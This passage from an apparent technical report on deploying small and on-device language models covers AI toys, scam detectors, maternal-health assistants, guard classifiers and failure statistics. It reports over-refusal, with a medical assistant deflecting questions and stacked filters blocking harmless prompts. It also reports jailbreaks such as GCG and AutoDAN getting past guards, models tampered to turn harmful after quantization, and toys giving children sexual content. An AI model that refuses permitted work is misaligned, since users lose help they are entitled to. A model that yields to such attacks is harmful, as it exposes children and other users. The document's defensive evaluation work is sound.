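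Before a call takes effect, ordinary code can compare the house number with the open job, reject dates outside working hours, cap refunds and stop an agent after a set number of calls. Where possible, the app should fill in values itself. If the engineer has the job for number 12 open, the model doesn't need to write the address. Strict checks also block good work. LibreDB's server refused 3,464 reports because it could not verify their citations, and in a few captured refusals the model had cited the right result under a slightly wrong field name. Operators should therefore log what their checks reject as well as what they accept.

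Operators can also test checks in code without the model. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) records an agent's proposed actions, keeps them fixed, and then introduces faults to see how they affect the system the actions are meant to change. A common idempotency safeguard gives each request a unique number so that the server ignores repeats. That would prevent the double booking after a timeout, but the app must still find out whether the first attempt went through before it tells the engineer that someone is coming on Tuesday.

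## Phones, toys and other devices with a built-in model

A model on a customer's device runs without server-side filters, and the operator usually has no record of its mistakes. It is also harder to fix than a model on the operator's own server, which the operator can replace overnight. If the company behind the heating engineer's app releases a better model, his tablet needs a connection and a few gigabytes of free storage to get it, and some tablets will run the old one for years.

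Devices also differ in processor, memory and runtime version. These differences can change a model's answers (discussed in the section on drifting answers) or prevent it from running.

Voice input adds another source of error. A speech recognizer first turns the sound into text, and it usually passes its best guess to the model without indicating how uncertain it is. If it transcribes "number 13" as "number 30", the model receives a clear request about the wrong house.

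Then there are the users. A three-year-old talking to a toy can't judge its answers and is unlikely to report a bad one.

### Local models and connected devices

Many talking devices contain no language model. They have a microphone, a speaker and a Wi-Fi chip, and they send what they record to a server. According to The New York Times' *They're stuffed animals, they're also AI chatbots*, plush toys from the US company Curio work this way, using a voice box in a zipped back pocket to connect to a language model. Common Sense Media tested Curio's Grem and two other toys, Bondu and Miko 3, for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). The organization describes AI toys in general as internet-connected products and rated their overall risk "unacceptable".

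A connected toy and a local model have nearly opposite safety problems. The toy's maker can log conversations, filter them and fix a fault in every unit at once. But the family sends recordings of a child to a company that may say little about what it does with them. Santa Clara University's *Bunnies that switch voices, sunflowers that claim to be cacti* quotes the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, which could find no fine print from one toymaker on what data its toys collect.

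A toy's bad answer is evidence about small models only if a small model produced it. In the best-known cases, either a small model did not produce the answer or it is not known whether one did.

### Toys that gave children the wrong answer

PIRG tested three AI toys in 2025, and all three told the testers where to find dangerous objects in the house, such as matches and knives. TechRadar's *Would you buy your kids an AI teddy bear?* adds that one gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexually explicit topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. That toy was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy. Malwarebytes' *AI teddy bear for kids responds with sexual content* covered the findings on 21 November 2025, and FoloToy withdrew the bear from sale for a time.

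Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large hosted model, so a small model can't be the cause. The more likely causes are a general-purpose model trained to talk to adults, a thin layer of instructions on top, and long conversations.

PIRG's follow-up report, in December 2025, had similar findings. An innocent chat with Alilo's Smart AI Bunny about Peppa Pig and *The Lion King* led within twenty minutes to a definition of "kink" and tips on choosing a safe word. The box lists GPT-4o mini as the model. OpenAI has never published that model's parameter count, and it runs on a server, so the toy is also poor evidence about on-device models. The drift resembles Cisco's multi-turn results, except that nobody was trying to trick the toy.

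My Baby Bunny, a plush toy that was in the news in November 2026, failed differently. It sells in Britain for £75 and is advertised for children aged three and up. NDTV's *AI Toy For Children Makes Chilling 'Killing You' Remark When Stress Tested* lists, in order, the questions the BBC reporter Nicola Bryan asked it. It plainly explained how babies are made and what sperm is, but when she asked how the sperm meets the egg, it declined to give "explicit sexual details". She then asked what "sexual" meant. It replied "I can't help with killing you", and told her to call the emergency services and move away from anything she could use to hurt herself. It apologized when she pointed out that she had not mentioned self-harm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Toy Marketed for Three-Year-Olds Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You'*.

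At least three faults could produce that reply:

- The speech recognizer may have misheard the question, which is TechRadar's guess. Recognizers tend to do worse with young children's voices than with adults', so a child could trigger this more often than a reporter.
- A filter may have put the question in the wrong category and played a script for self-harm. IBTimes UK leans towards this explanation, and the standard wording of the advice fits it.
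- The model may have mixed up two kinds of refusal it had learned, since the previous turn was already a refusal.

The text that the recognizer passed to the model would probably settle the matter, but the BBC couldn't trace the maker to ask for it. Nobody has established which model the toy uses or whether it runs on a server. Press reports disagree about what "Doubao" refers to. NDTV gives it as the toy's original name, IBTimes UK treats it as a separate toy, and Nigerian Tribune's *'I can't help you kill yourself'* treats it as the maker. ByteDance's chatbot is also called Doubao, but that does not show that the toy uses ByteDance's model.

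In a Cambridge University study of another toy, Gabbo, a five-year-old said "I love you" to it. According to The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells*, the toy replied, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." This reads like a moderation notice for adults, possibly because a filter blocked the exchange and nobody had rewritten its message for children. If so, the exchange would be logged as a case of the filter working. The researchers worry, according to the University of Cambridge's *New report calls for AI toy safety standards*, that a child who tells a toy about a feeling instead of telling a parent may get comfort from neither.

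The BBC also lent My Baby Bunny and Grem to a family for a week. According to Media Drum World's *AI toys* (2026), a news item its newsroom compiled with AI-assisted tools, the parents heard nothing that worried them but complained that Grem talked non-stop and My Baby Bunny was slow. A week of ordinary use doesn't test the same things as half an hour of awkward questions, some of which a curious child will eventually ask.

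### Scam warnings on phones and in browsers

Scam detectors have a better reason than most products to run locally because they read people's private messages. On 14 October 2026, Google DeepMind and Singapore's Government Technology Agency announced a detector for Android phones that analyses chats in apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. They trained it on anonymized scam reports and tested it on synthetic conversations that imitate local speech, according to The Straits Times' *Google DeepMind, GovTech developing first-of-its-kind scam detection AI model for Android users*. There is no release date yet.

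Clubic's *Google teste une IA capable de démasquer les escrocs* describes a two-stage scam detector that Google is testing. A light program checks every incoming message. If it flags something, a specialized version of Gemma reads a longer stretch of the chat and looks for manipulation, such as a fake recruiter who builds trust for days before asking for a fee. This saves battery, but a scam that the light program misses never reaches Gemma. If each stage caught 90% of the scams that reached it, the two together would catch 81%.

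Google has not published detailed figures on how many scams the system catches or how often it raises a false alarm. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because most chats are innocent. Suppose one chat in 1,000 is a scam, and the detector catches 81% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of other chats. Among 100,000 chats, it would flag 81 scams and 999 innocent chats. Only about 7.5% of the warnings would be correct, and people would soon learn to dismiss them. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about 89% of the warnings would be correct.

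DeepMind promises that neither Google nor the government will be able to read users' conversations. This privacy is the design's main attraction, but it also means that nobody can count the scams the detector misses unless victims report them. Google plans to keep training the model on new scam tactics, and each new version will have to be delivered to users' phones.

Google's Scam Detection feature warns Pixel owners during suspicious phone calls. Google says on its *Use Scam Detection* page that the feature is "not 100% accurate". In May 2026 it required a Pixel 6 or later in the United States but a Pixel 9 or later in Britain, India and most of the other countries it covered.

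Chrome on desktop computers uses Gemini Nano, the model also built into Android, to judge suspicious pages. Finextra's *Google integrates LLM Gemini Nano to prevent evolving scams* reports Google's view that a language model can handle new scams because it copes with varied and complicated websites. Google began with technical support scams and planned to add scams about parcels and unpaid road tolls, according to The Hacker News' *Google rolls out on-device AI* (2025). Google says its Enhanced Protection mode, which includes this check, keeps users twice as safe as the standard mode, but that figure covers the whole mode, so it shows little about how well the small model performs.

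Since Chrome 138, released in June 2025, any website has also been able to use Chrome's built-in model to summarize text. Google at first limited free-form prompts to browser extensions and sites in a trial. The site's operator doesn't choose the model or its version, and a browser update can replace the model after the operator has finished testing. Some visitors' computers lack the disk space or memory to run the model, so the site needs another way to do the task.

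### Two assistants for maternal health

The most detailed evaluations of small models on a device come from two offline assistants for maternal health in Africa. Both are preprints.

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, where many facilities lack a reliable internet connection. When a nurse types a question, the app searches 87 clinical guideline documents stored on the device and picks the three most relevant passages. Gemma 4 E4B, compressed to 4 bits, then writes an answer that cites them. Ren tested the system on 312 clinical cases written by nurses in Kenya. A judge model counted how many of the expected key facts each answer covered and rated how likely the answer was to cause harm.

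| Model and prompt | Key facts covered (%) | Told the nurse to refer instead of answering (%) | Potentially harmful (%) | Dangerous (answers of 312) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B, plain prompt | 13.9 | 32.7 | 12.8 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, revised prompt | 27.9 | 3.2 | 15.7 | 1 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, plain prompt | 29.7 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 4 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, revised prompt | 35.1 | 0.6 | 31.4 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, revised prompt | 42.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 0 |

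With the plain prompt, the app's model avoided a third of the questions with some form of "see a doctor", which is little use to the only clinician on a ward. Ren rewrote the prompt to address the user as a clinician and ask for first steps before any referral. This doubled the share of key facts covered, but the share of answers judged "potentially harmful" also rose by about three percentage points, to 49 answers. The judge used "potentially harmful" for a small risk that someone would often catch, and "dangerous" for an answer that would do harm if the nurse followed it.

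Ren had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, recheck the answers flagged as dangerous. It cleared Gemma 4's only flagged answer, which gave standard first aid for a choking child. It agreed that most of Gemma 3n's flagged answers were dangerous, including a syphilis dose about ten times too low and an antibiotic that is unsafe for a jaundiced newborn. Gemma 3n covered more of the key facts, but Ren chose Gemma 4 because it was safer. Ren has no clinical training and notes that no clinician has confirmed these judgments.

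The 397-billion-parameter Qwen model gave potentially harmful answers to 12.5% of the cases, only three percentage points less than the small model in the app. Some of the potentially harmful answers from both models are therefore probably due to a strict judge, hard cases or unhelpful passages. Size had a clearer effect when Ren removed the guideline passages. The share of potentially harmful answers was then 26% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4, 16% for the 4-billion version and 6% to 9% for versions with 26 billion or more parameters.

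Surprisingly, the app's model covered fewer key facts with the passages (27.9%) than without them (32.8%). The wording of a question could also affect the quality of the answer. When asked about a pregnant patient with "severe nausea", the system found a passage on treatment and named specific drugs. When the question used the clinical term for the same condition, "hyperemesis gravidarum", the search returned a definition and a student exercise, and the answer recommended "an antiemetic" without naming one. Ren keeps the passages anyway, because a nurse can check an answer that cites its source.

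Ren found no score that could be used to decide whether a search seems to have gone well enough to use its passages. The similarity score separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones with an AUROC of 0.72, but in a test on Gemma 3n it was no better than chance at predicting whether the passages would improve the answer.

The other assistant was rated much higher. In *Offline-First Quantized AI*, Okenla, Maurice and colleagues (2026) describe an Android app for pregnant women, carers and community health workers in Nigeria. They first compared Gemma 4 E2B with Qwen3.5 0.8B in 45 conversations. Qwen was faster and used less memory, but they chose Gemma because it kept track of the conversation more consistently. Clinicians then accepted 147 of Gemma's 150 answers, with an average quality score of 3.80 out of 4.

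Three of the 150 answers were rejected, so the true rejection rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 5.7%. All the researchers work for HelpMum Africa, the organization behind the app, and its in-house doctors wrote the questions. Only 20 of the 150 questions described an emergency, where a bad answer does the most harm.

Okenla and colleagues used the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, the same size for which Ren's judge model rated 26% of answers harmful. The choice of model is therefore unlikely to explain why one assistant looks so much safer than the other. The studies used different questions, prompts and thresholds for harm, and clinicians graded the answers in one while a judge model graded them in the other. An operator can't take either figure as the failure rate of Gemma 4 in medical use.

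The two studies agree more closely about stored passages. Okenla and colleagues compared 74 answers with and without them. The passages improved 11 answers and made 4 worse. Another 52 were comparable, and 7 were worse for no clear reason. Adding passages to the prompt can therefore make an answer worse, even when clinicians have approved every passage.

Neither study shows how people use the answers. Funding delays stopped Ren's planned trial with nurse-midwives, and Okenla and colleagues used prepared questions. The studies also have different intended readers. Ren prompts the model to give drug names and doses because a nurse can question them, but the same answers would be much riskier in an app for patients. Ren also withdrew a Swahili version because nobody had evaluated it, so the app is only in English, although it is meant for a mostly Swahili-speaking setting.

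### One model file on different hardware

Ren found a fault that depends on which chip runs the model. On the test tablet's graphics processor, the output became an endless row of asterisks once the prompt and reply together passed about 5,000 tokens. The main processor answered the same prompt normally. Both used the same model file, but the graphics processor calculated with 16-bit numbers and the main processor with 32-bit numbers. Past that length, the coarser 16-bit rounding made the model loop.

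The collapse happened on every run. Forcing the graphics processor to use 32-bit numbers removed it, but made long queries 21% to 34% slower. Ren instead capped the total text at 4,096 tokens. A developer who tested only short questions, or only on the main processor, would release the app without seeing the collapse, though a nurse would notice a screen full of asterisks.

Speed and memory also vary enough to change which model an operator can offer. On a top-end tablet with 16 GB of memory, a typical answer took about 43 seconds on the main processor and 19 on the graphics processor, using the older prompt, which gave shorter answers. Ren estimates that the cheaper hardware common in clinics would be about half as fast, which would put the main processor well past Ren's one-minute limit. The graphics processor may not be usable on that hardware, because the software it needs reportedly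 fails without an error on some common chips.

The 4-billion-parameter model needs a device with at least 6 GB of memory, while the 2-billion version runs on 4 GB. Since the smaller model gave more harmful answers in Ren's tests, a clinic with cheaper phones that have less memory would get the less safe assistant. HelpMum's app, running the smaller model on a 6 GB phone, took a median of 14.3 seconds to answer, though the team tested only one handset.

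Hardware doesn't always change the answers. Ren ran most of the tests on a server and then repeated 669 questions on the tablet, where the model did as well or better on every measure. Stratosphere Laboratory, a security research group in Prague, used small models on a Raspberry Pi 5 to explain network alerts without sending anything to the cloud (*Summarizing Security Alerts on a Raspberry Pi, Part 1*, 2026). In its tests, the runtime mattered more than the choice of model, and long prompts hurt some models much more than others. An operator who compares models on a desktop and then picks a runtime for the device may be putting effort into the less important choice.

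### Which laws reach these products

AI laws aimed at the largest models mostly set their threshold by the computation used in training. A common estimate of that computation is six operations per parameter per training token. For a model with 3 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens, that gives

$$6 \times (3 \times 10^{9}) \times (9 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.6 \times 10^{23}$$

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. California's law on frontier models starts at $10^{26}$. Models small enough to fit on a phone fall below both thresholds, however many phones run them.

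Some rules about how a product is used apply whatever the size of its model. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban would cover a toy that manipulated a child in this way, but probably not one that gave a confused answer.

The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation covers harm to children's mental health as well as physical injury. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 but applies only from 1 August 2030. Until then, toys are governed by the 2009 directive, which predates today's chatbots.

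Britain is still deciding on its toy safety rules, and a consultation on them that covered AI closed on 6 October 2026. On 3 November, according to Media Drum World, a cross-party group of MPs and peers asked retailers to stop selling AI toys until independent tests show that they are safe, including for children's psychological development and privacy. The group also asked ministers to ban supplying under-16s with toys that have generative chatbots.

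For most operators, the EU's new Product Liability Directive may matter more than any of these. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A maker can be liable for a defect caused by an update or by its failure to supply a safety update within its control, so makers of devices with a built-in model have a legal reason to keep a way to replace the model after sale. The directive also covers medically recognized psychological harm. If the maker is outside the EU, an injured buyer can claim against the importer and, in some circumstances, the online marketplace, which would matter for a toy whose maker the buyer cannot find.

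## Filters and fallbacks around a small model

An operator who can't retrain a small model can still put checks around it. Each kind of check catches different failures.

| Protection | What it reads | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The user's message | Harmful requests, familiar jailbreak wrappers | Harm that appears only in the reply |
| Output classifier | The reply, usually with the message | Harmful text, whatever prompted it | Fluent wrong answers |
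| Validator in ordinary code | Fields in the reply | Missing fields, impossible dates, a house number that doesn't match the open job | Plausible wrong values |
| Abstention | A sign of unreliability, such as disagreement between several replies | Guesses | Errors the model repeats every time |
| Escalation | A signal from any of the other checks | Whatever a larger model or a person gets right | Failures that trigger no signal |

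Guard classifiers screen for harm, not truth. If the boiler app invents a cold pressure, a guard model would classify the sentence as harmless, so adding one won't fix confabulation. Validators are predictable and take little compute, but they only work on values that code can check against a known value or rule. For tool calls, limited permissions and a confirmation screen give more protection than any classifier.

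### A filter small enough for a phone

*LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes an input classifier that runs on the phone. It is meant to protect against open models that an attacker has altered to become harmful only after quantization. Because the classifier doesn't depend on the model's weights, it still works if the model no longer refuses any request.

One prompt filter for phones uses ELECTRA, a text classifier with 15 million parameters. It was fine-tuned to separate answerable from unanswerable prompts, using 2,440 prompts that GPT-4o generated across 61 kinds of harm, half of each type. The app runs the classifier on each message and either passes the message to the model or blocks it. This took about 135 milliseconds on average across three phones. In tests with seven small models, the filter removed at least 87% of unsafe replies on average.

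The paper's 94% filtering accuracy was measured on two sets of harmful requests with no harmless ones, so it is a detection rate and doesn't measure false alarms. On prompts that Nakka and colleagues generated with GPT-4o, the filter's two error rates were 1.61% and 2.92%. One of these is the share of harmless prompts it blocked, but which one depends on the class the paper counts as positive. The filter will probably block harmless messages from real users more often, because these test prompts came from the same generator as its training data. It also protects the model only inside the app, since anyone who copies out the model file can run it without the filter.

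### Letting a tiny model answer first

An input classifier has to judge from the request alone what a model might do with it. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, a conference paper from May 2026, let a tiny model take the bait first:

1. A draft model with 125 or 135 million parameters writes 20 replies to the message.
2. Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard from Meta, labels each reply safe or unsafe. A refusal by the draft model also counts as a warning sign.
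3. If more than 15% of the replies look unsafe, the system refuses. Otherwise it sends the message to the large model that the user is talking to.

Many jailbreaks written for large models also work on small ones at least some of the time, but small models almost never give unsafe replies to ordinary requests. Because the draft model's refusals are weak, it is useful for detecting jailbreaks.

The method reduced missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average compared with the same guard reading only the message. Nearly all of that reduction came from one attack, GCG, which adds strings of optimized gibberish to the request. Missed jailbreaks fell by 57% for GCG but by only 7.7% for AutoDAN, which writes fluent prompts. Llama Guard 2 alone caught 71.6% of the AutoDAN prompts aimed at one 70-billion-parameter model, so a fifth or more of those prompts probably still get through even with the method.

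Both the old and new methods let through 98% of harmless prompts. These were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, which are the easiest kind to let through. Detecting an attack took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds on a data-centre processor, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for the guard alone. Waiting for the large model to finish and then screening its reply took up to 334 seconds.

In this measured cascade, the models that need less compute run first, and the one that needs the most runs only if they raise no alarm. The cascade is much less attractive when the main model is small, because the guard would then be larger than the model it protects. Screening the small model's reply with a smaller guard makes more sense.

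### Guard models fail like other small models

Most guard models are language models fine-tuned to write a verdict such as "unsafe". The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 has 1 billion parameters, the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma has 2 billion, and the smallest version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion. Guard models can misread a request, break their output format or follow the wrong instruction, just like the models they screen.

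In the single-author preprint *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found several failures in ten guard models. Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter guard answered the message instead of classifying it in 13.6% of replies, sometimes writing the harmful text it should have blocked. IBM's 5-billion-parameter guard answered instead of classifying in 11.1%. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven prompt templates. An operator also has to decide what the app does with a verdict it can't read, since treating it as "safe" lets the message through and treating it as "unsafe" refuses a customer.

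The more important result concerns unfamiliar prompts. Young tested the guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones, most of which disguised harmful requests as business or research questions. Young's accuracy figures combine harmful and harmless prompts, which exaggerates permissive guards' drop in accuracy on the new prompts because 135 of the 145 were harmful. The table uses Young's totals to separate harmful from harmless prompts, and it gives ranges because Young doesn't score the ten harmless new prompts separately.

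| Guard | Public harmful prompts caught (%) | New harmful prompts caught (%) | Harmless prompts misjudged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59 | 47–55 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48 | 22–30 | 6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90 | 29–36 | 9 |

Llama Guard 3 1B's accuracy fell by only 9.9 points, which is why Young suggests that it may be a better choice against new attacks. But it also misjudged more than a third of harmless prompts, so its accuracy was already close to chance and had little room to fall. Qwen3Guard's steep drop looks more like the result of familiarity with public test sets, though Young can't prove that it trained on them.

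Some of the new prompts are also debatable. In one, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. A real vendor might well ask the same thing, so a guard that lets the message through hasn't clearly failed.

A guard's error profile can reverse from one test to another. In Young's test, ShieldGemma let nearly all harmless prompts through but missed most harmful ones. According to *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guards, the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocked safe content much more often than they missed harmful content. The two studies used different prompts, and TRACE also covers replies and written-out reasoning. An operator therefore can't rely on a guard's error rates from someone else's test.

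### Guards in other languages

Developers usually report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of harmful messages caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives the 0.6-billion-parameter model an average F1 of 88.1 on English prompts. The model labels prompts "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and the average counts "controversial" as either safe or unsafe on each test, whichever scored better. An operator has to pick one setting in advance, and always counting it as unsafe lowers the average to 84.7.

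On a multilingual set of toxic prompts, the same guard's F1 in the strict setting was 90.2 in English and 72.2 across 30 less common languages. In the loose setting, it was 73.9 in English and 37.5 across the other languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares guards' verdicts with human labels on replies to 50 harmful prompts per language. Qwen's guard matched the human labels for 100% of the replies in Korean but only 70% in Swahili, while Google's matched 88% in Korean and 64% in Swahili.

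A guard can also wrongly flag safe prompts in languages it saw little of in training. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that its 0.8-billion-parameter input guard wrongly flagged 68.5% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones. The guard missed few harmful prompts in those languages (5.8% and 8.7%), but only because it flagged most prompts in them. A version five times larger still flagged 60.7% and 52.6% of safe prompts. The paper attributes these errors to thin training data in those languages, which is consistent with the small improvement from a larger model.

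The paper gives its English baseline as 4.3% in the text but 22.1% in the language table. If the higher figure is correct, the guard is no worse in Chinese, Japanese and Korean than in English, but the Indic and Southeast Asian rates are bad against either baseline.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful messages are rare, so a filter for them has the same problem with false alarms as the scam detector. Suppose an app receives a million messages, one in a thousand of them harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful messages. It also flags 2% of the other 999,000, which is 19,980. The share of alarms that are real is

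$$\frac{900}{900 + 19{,}980} \approx 4.3\%$$

The filter flags about 22 harmless messages for each harmful one it stops. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely improve this ratio, because it would add only 100 real alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half the alarms to be real.

If the app blocks everything the filter flags, it will needlessly refuse those 19,980 messages. If the refusals were spread evenly, someone who sends 20 harmless messages a week would have a one-in-three chance of at least one refusal that week ($1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$). In practice they are uneven, because alarming words set filters off. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection. IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three, while Qwen3Guard's rate rose from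 0% to 3.5%. Guards that react to vocabulary in this way would wrongly flag more messages from someone like a heating engineer, who regularly writes about gas leaks, ignition and carbon monoxide.

Real guards may also do much worse than 2%. *Exstill* (2026) reports that two Qwen3Guard models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of a harmless test set, while the chip developers' own 4-billion-parameter guard flagged 9.8%. The comparison may favor the developers' guard because they ran it themselves. If an app's users wrote like that test set, even a 9.8% rate would mean nearly 100,000 needless refusals per million messages.

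The wording of a refusal also matters. The toy that answered a harmless question with what read like a crisis message may have been playing a scripted reply triggered by a false alarm.

Adding filters makes over-refusal worse if any one of them can block a message. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured this on 100 harmless prompts paired with harmful ones. The model left 8 of the harmless prompts unanswered with no safeguards, 26 with an 8-billion-parameter guard, and 56 with six other safeguards combined.

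Requiring two filters to agree has the opposite effect. If a second filter with the same error rates checked only the 20,880 flagged messages, and its mistakes were independent, 810 harmful and about 400 harmless messages would remain flagged. Two thirds of the alarms would then be real, but the system would miss 90 more harmful messages. Two filters that both react to the word "explosion" would make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. The HaloGuard developers propose a similar arrangement, in which the 0.8-billion-parameter model checks every message, the 4-billion-parameter model checks uncertain ones, and people review whatever remains unclear. They tested the two models separately but not together.

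Human reviewers would need 174 hours to check 20,880 alarms at 30 seconds each, and with 22 false alarms for each real one, they will start to dismiss alarms without reading them. It makes more sense to reserve human review for the second stage, and to respond to a weak alarm by logging it or asking the user what they meant instead of refusing.

### Deciding when a question is too hard

Routing means deciding which model should handle a request. A router can decide before the small model answers, using rules about topic, language or length, or a classifier trained on past questions and grades of the small model's answers. This adds little delay, but the classifier learns only which kinds of question the small model tends to get wrong, and it needs new grades whenever the small model changes.

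The small model can also answer first, and the system can escalate to a larger model if a check fails. A check might fail because a validator rejects the answer, a search finds no source, or several replies disagree. The decision to escalate is then based on the actual answer, but two models must process each escalated question, which takes more time and computation. Escalation also sends the user's text to a server, which may defeat the purpose of choosing an on-device model.

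The signal requiring the least extra computation would be the small model's own stated confidence, but Pandey and colleagues' audit found it no better than chance. Their figures imply that Apple's model gave about 95% of its wrong factual answers a confidence of 80 or more, so a router that escalated only answers below 80 would keep nearly all of those errors on the phone. A different threshold that escalated half the questions would catch only about half the errors.

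Agreement among five replies works better. If a cascade had used it as the first stage on the trivia test described earlier, the small model would have kept 29 of the 103 questions, answered 24 of them correctly and escalated the other 74 to a larger model. If the larger model would get 90% of any set of these questions right, the cascade would answer about 91 of the 103 correctly, compared with 93 if the larger model answered them all.

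The saving would be tiny too. Take a small-model answer as one unit of cost and a large-model answer as 20, the middle of Sharma and Mehta's rough range. With $k$ small-model replies per question and a share $e$ escalated, the average cost per question is

$$C = k + 20e$$

For the trivia test, the cost is $5 + 20 \times 0.72 = 19.4$, compared with 20 for always using the large model. The operator would save 3% and lose a little accuracy, though 28% of the questions would never leave the phone. On a narrow task where five replies agree 90% of the time, the cost would fall to 7. Whether a cascade is worthwhile depends mostly on how often it escalates, which an operator can measure on its own questions before building the second stage.

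Without a signal in the cellar, the app can't use a second stage. It can save the question until the tablet reconnects, or show the page of the boiler manual that gives the pressure.

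## What a test result says about failures in production

Filters and fallbacks catch some failures, and the rest reach users. An operator who wants to know how many starts with a multiplication. If a product handles $Q$ requests and each fails with probability $p$, the expected number of failures is

$$E = Q \times p$$

At a million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 failures a day. A rate of one in a million means one failure a day on average, and a 63% chance of at least one on a given day. The operator usually has a fair idea of the number of requests per day, $Q$, but can only estimate the failure rate, $p$, from tests.

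### Tests with no failures, or only a few

A clean test doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero, because a model that sometimes fails can get through a short test by luck. If the trials are independent, the chance that all $n$ of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

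The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, so at a million requests a day the model could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't establish that. After 300 clean trials, the limit is 1%, or 10,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 million clean trials. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats plain sampling as infeasible for rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above one in a billion takes 3 billion clean trials, or about 95 years at one reply per second.

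If the test does find failures, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. With an observed rate $\hat p$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Three failures in 3,000 trials are consistent with a failure rate of 0.03% to 0.29%, or roughly 340 to 2,900 failures a day at a million requests. Estimates for common failures are uncertain too. Pal used 400 prompts per test, which leaves up to 5 percentage points of uncertainty on either side, so a gap of a few points between two models could be due to chance.

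### Two models that both fail 1% of the time

All these formulas assume that trials are independent, and whether they are depends on how the model fails. Suppose model A always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the others, while model B has a 1% chance of failing each time it runs a prompt. In a test that runs 1,000 different prompts once each, both fail about ten times, so you can't distinguish them by score.

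| Situation | Model A (repeatable failures) | Model B (random failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the ten prompts that failed | All ten fail again | Probably none fails |
| Retry once after a detected failure | Still fails 1% of the time | Fails 0.01% of the time |
| 100 prompts, 30 clean runs each | Upper limit of 3% | Upper limit of 0.1% |
| One input reaches a million devices | All of them fail, or none | About 10,000 fail |

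Retrying, like the voting described earlier, helps only with random failures, since model A repeats its mistakes. But attackers can also exploit random failures by retrying. If a model answers a harmful request 1% of the time, someone who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer.

The third row of the table is easy to get wrong. If failures are repeatable, running the same prompt again adds no information. Running 100 prompts 30 times each then gives only 100 independent trials, so 3,000 clean results would not support a limit of 0.1%. The test would miss model A altogether 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). To find repeatable failures, a tester needs to add prompts rather than run the same ones more times.

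### How real models fail

Real models fail in both ways. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), a single-author preprint, reports a test of four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts. The rest got the same label all 20 times, usually refusal.

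Labels were unstable mostly where the rules are unclear. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of requests for copyrighted text had unstable labels, but none of the 15 self-harm requests did. For this model, 5.1% of prompts changed label between runs at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. The changes at temperature 0 came from rounding on the graphics processor and from the judge, which sometimes labelled similar replies differently.

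A single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time, but this is weak evidence that one run is reliable, because only 5.9% of replies complied fully. A single run is therefore a poor way to find out which prompts are dangerous, though it is a reasonable way to estimate the average failure rate over many prompts, because unlucky failures and lucky passes tend to balance out.

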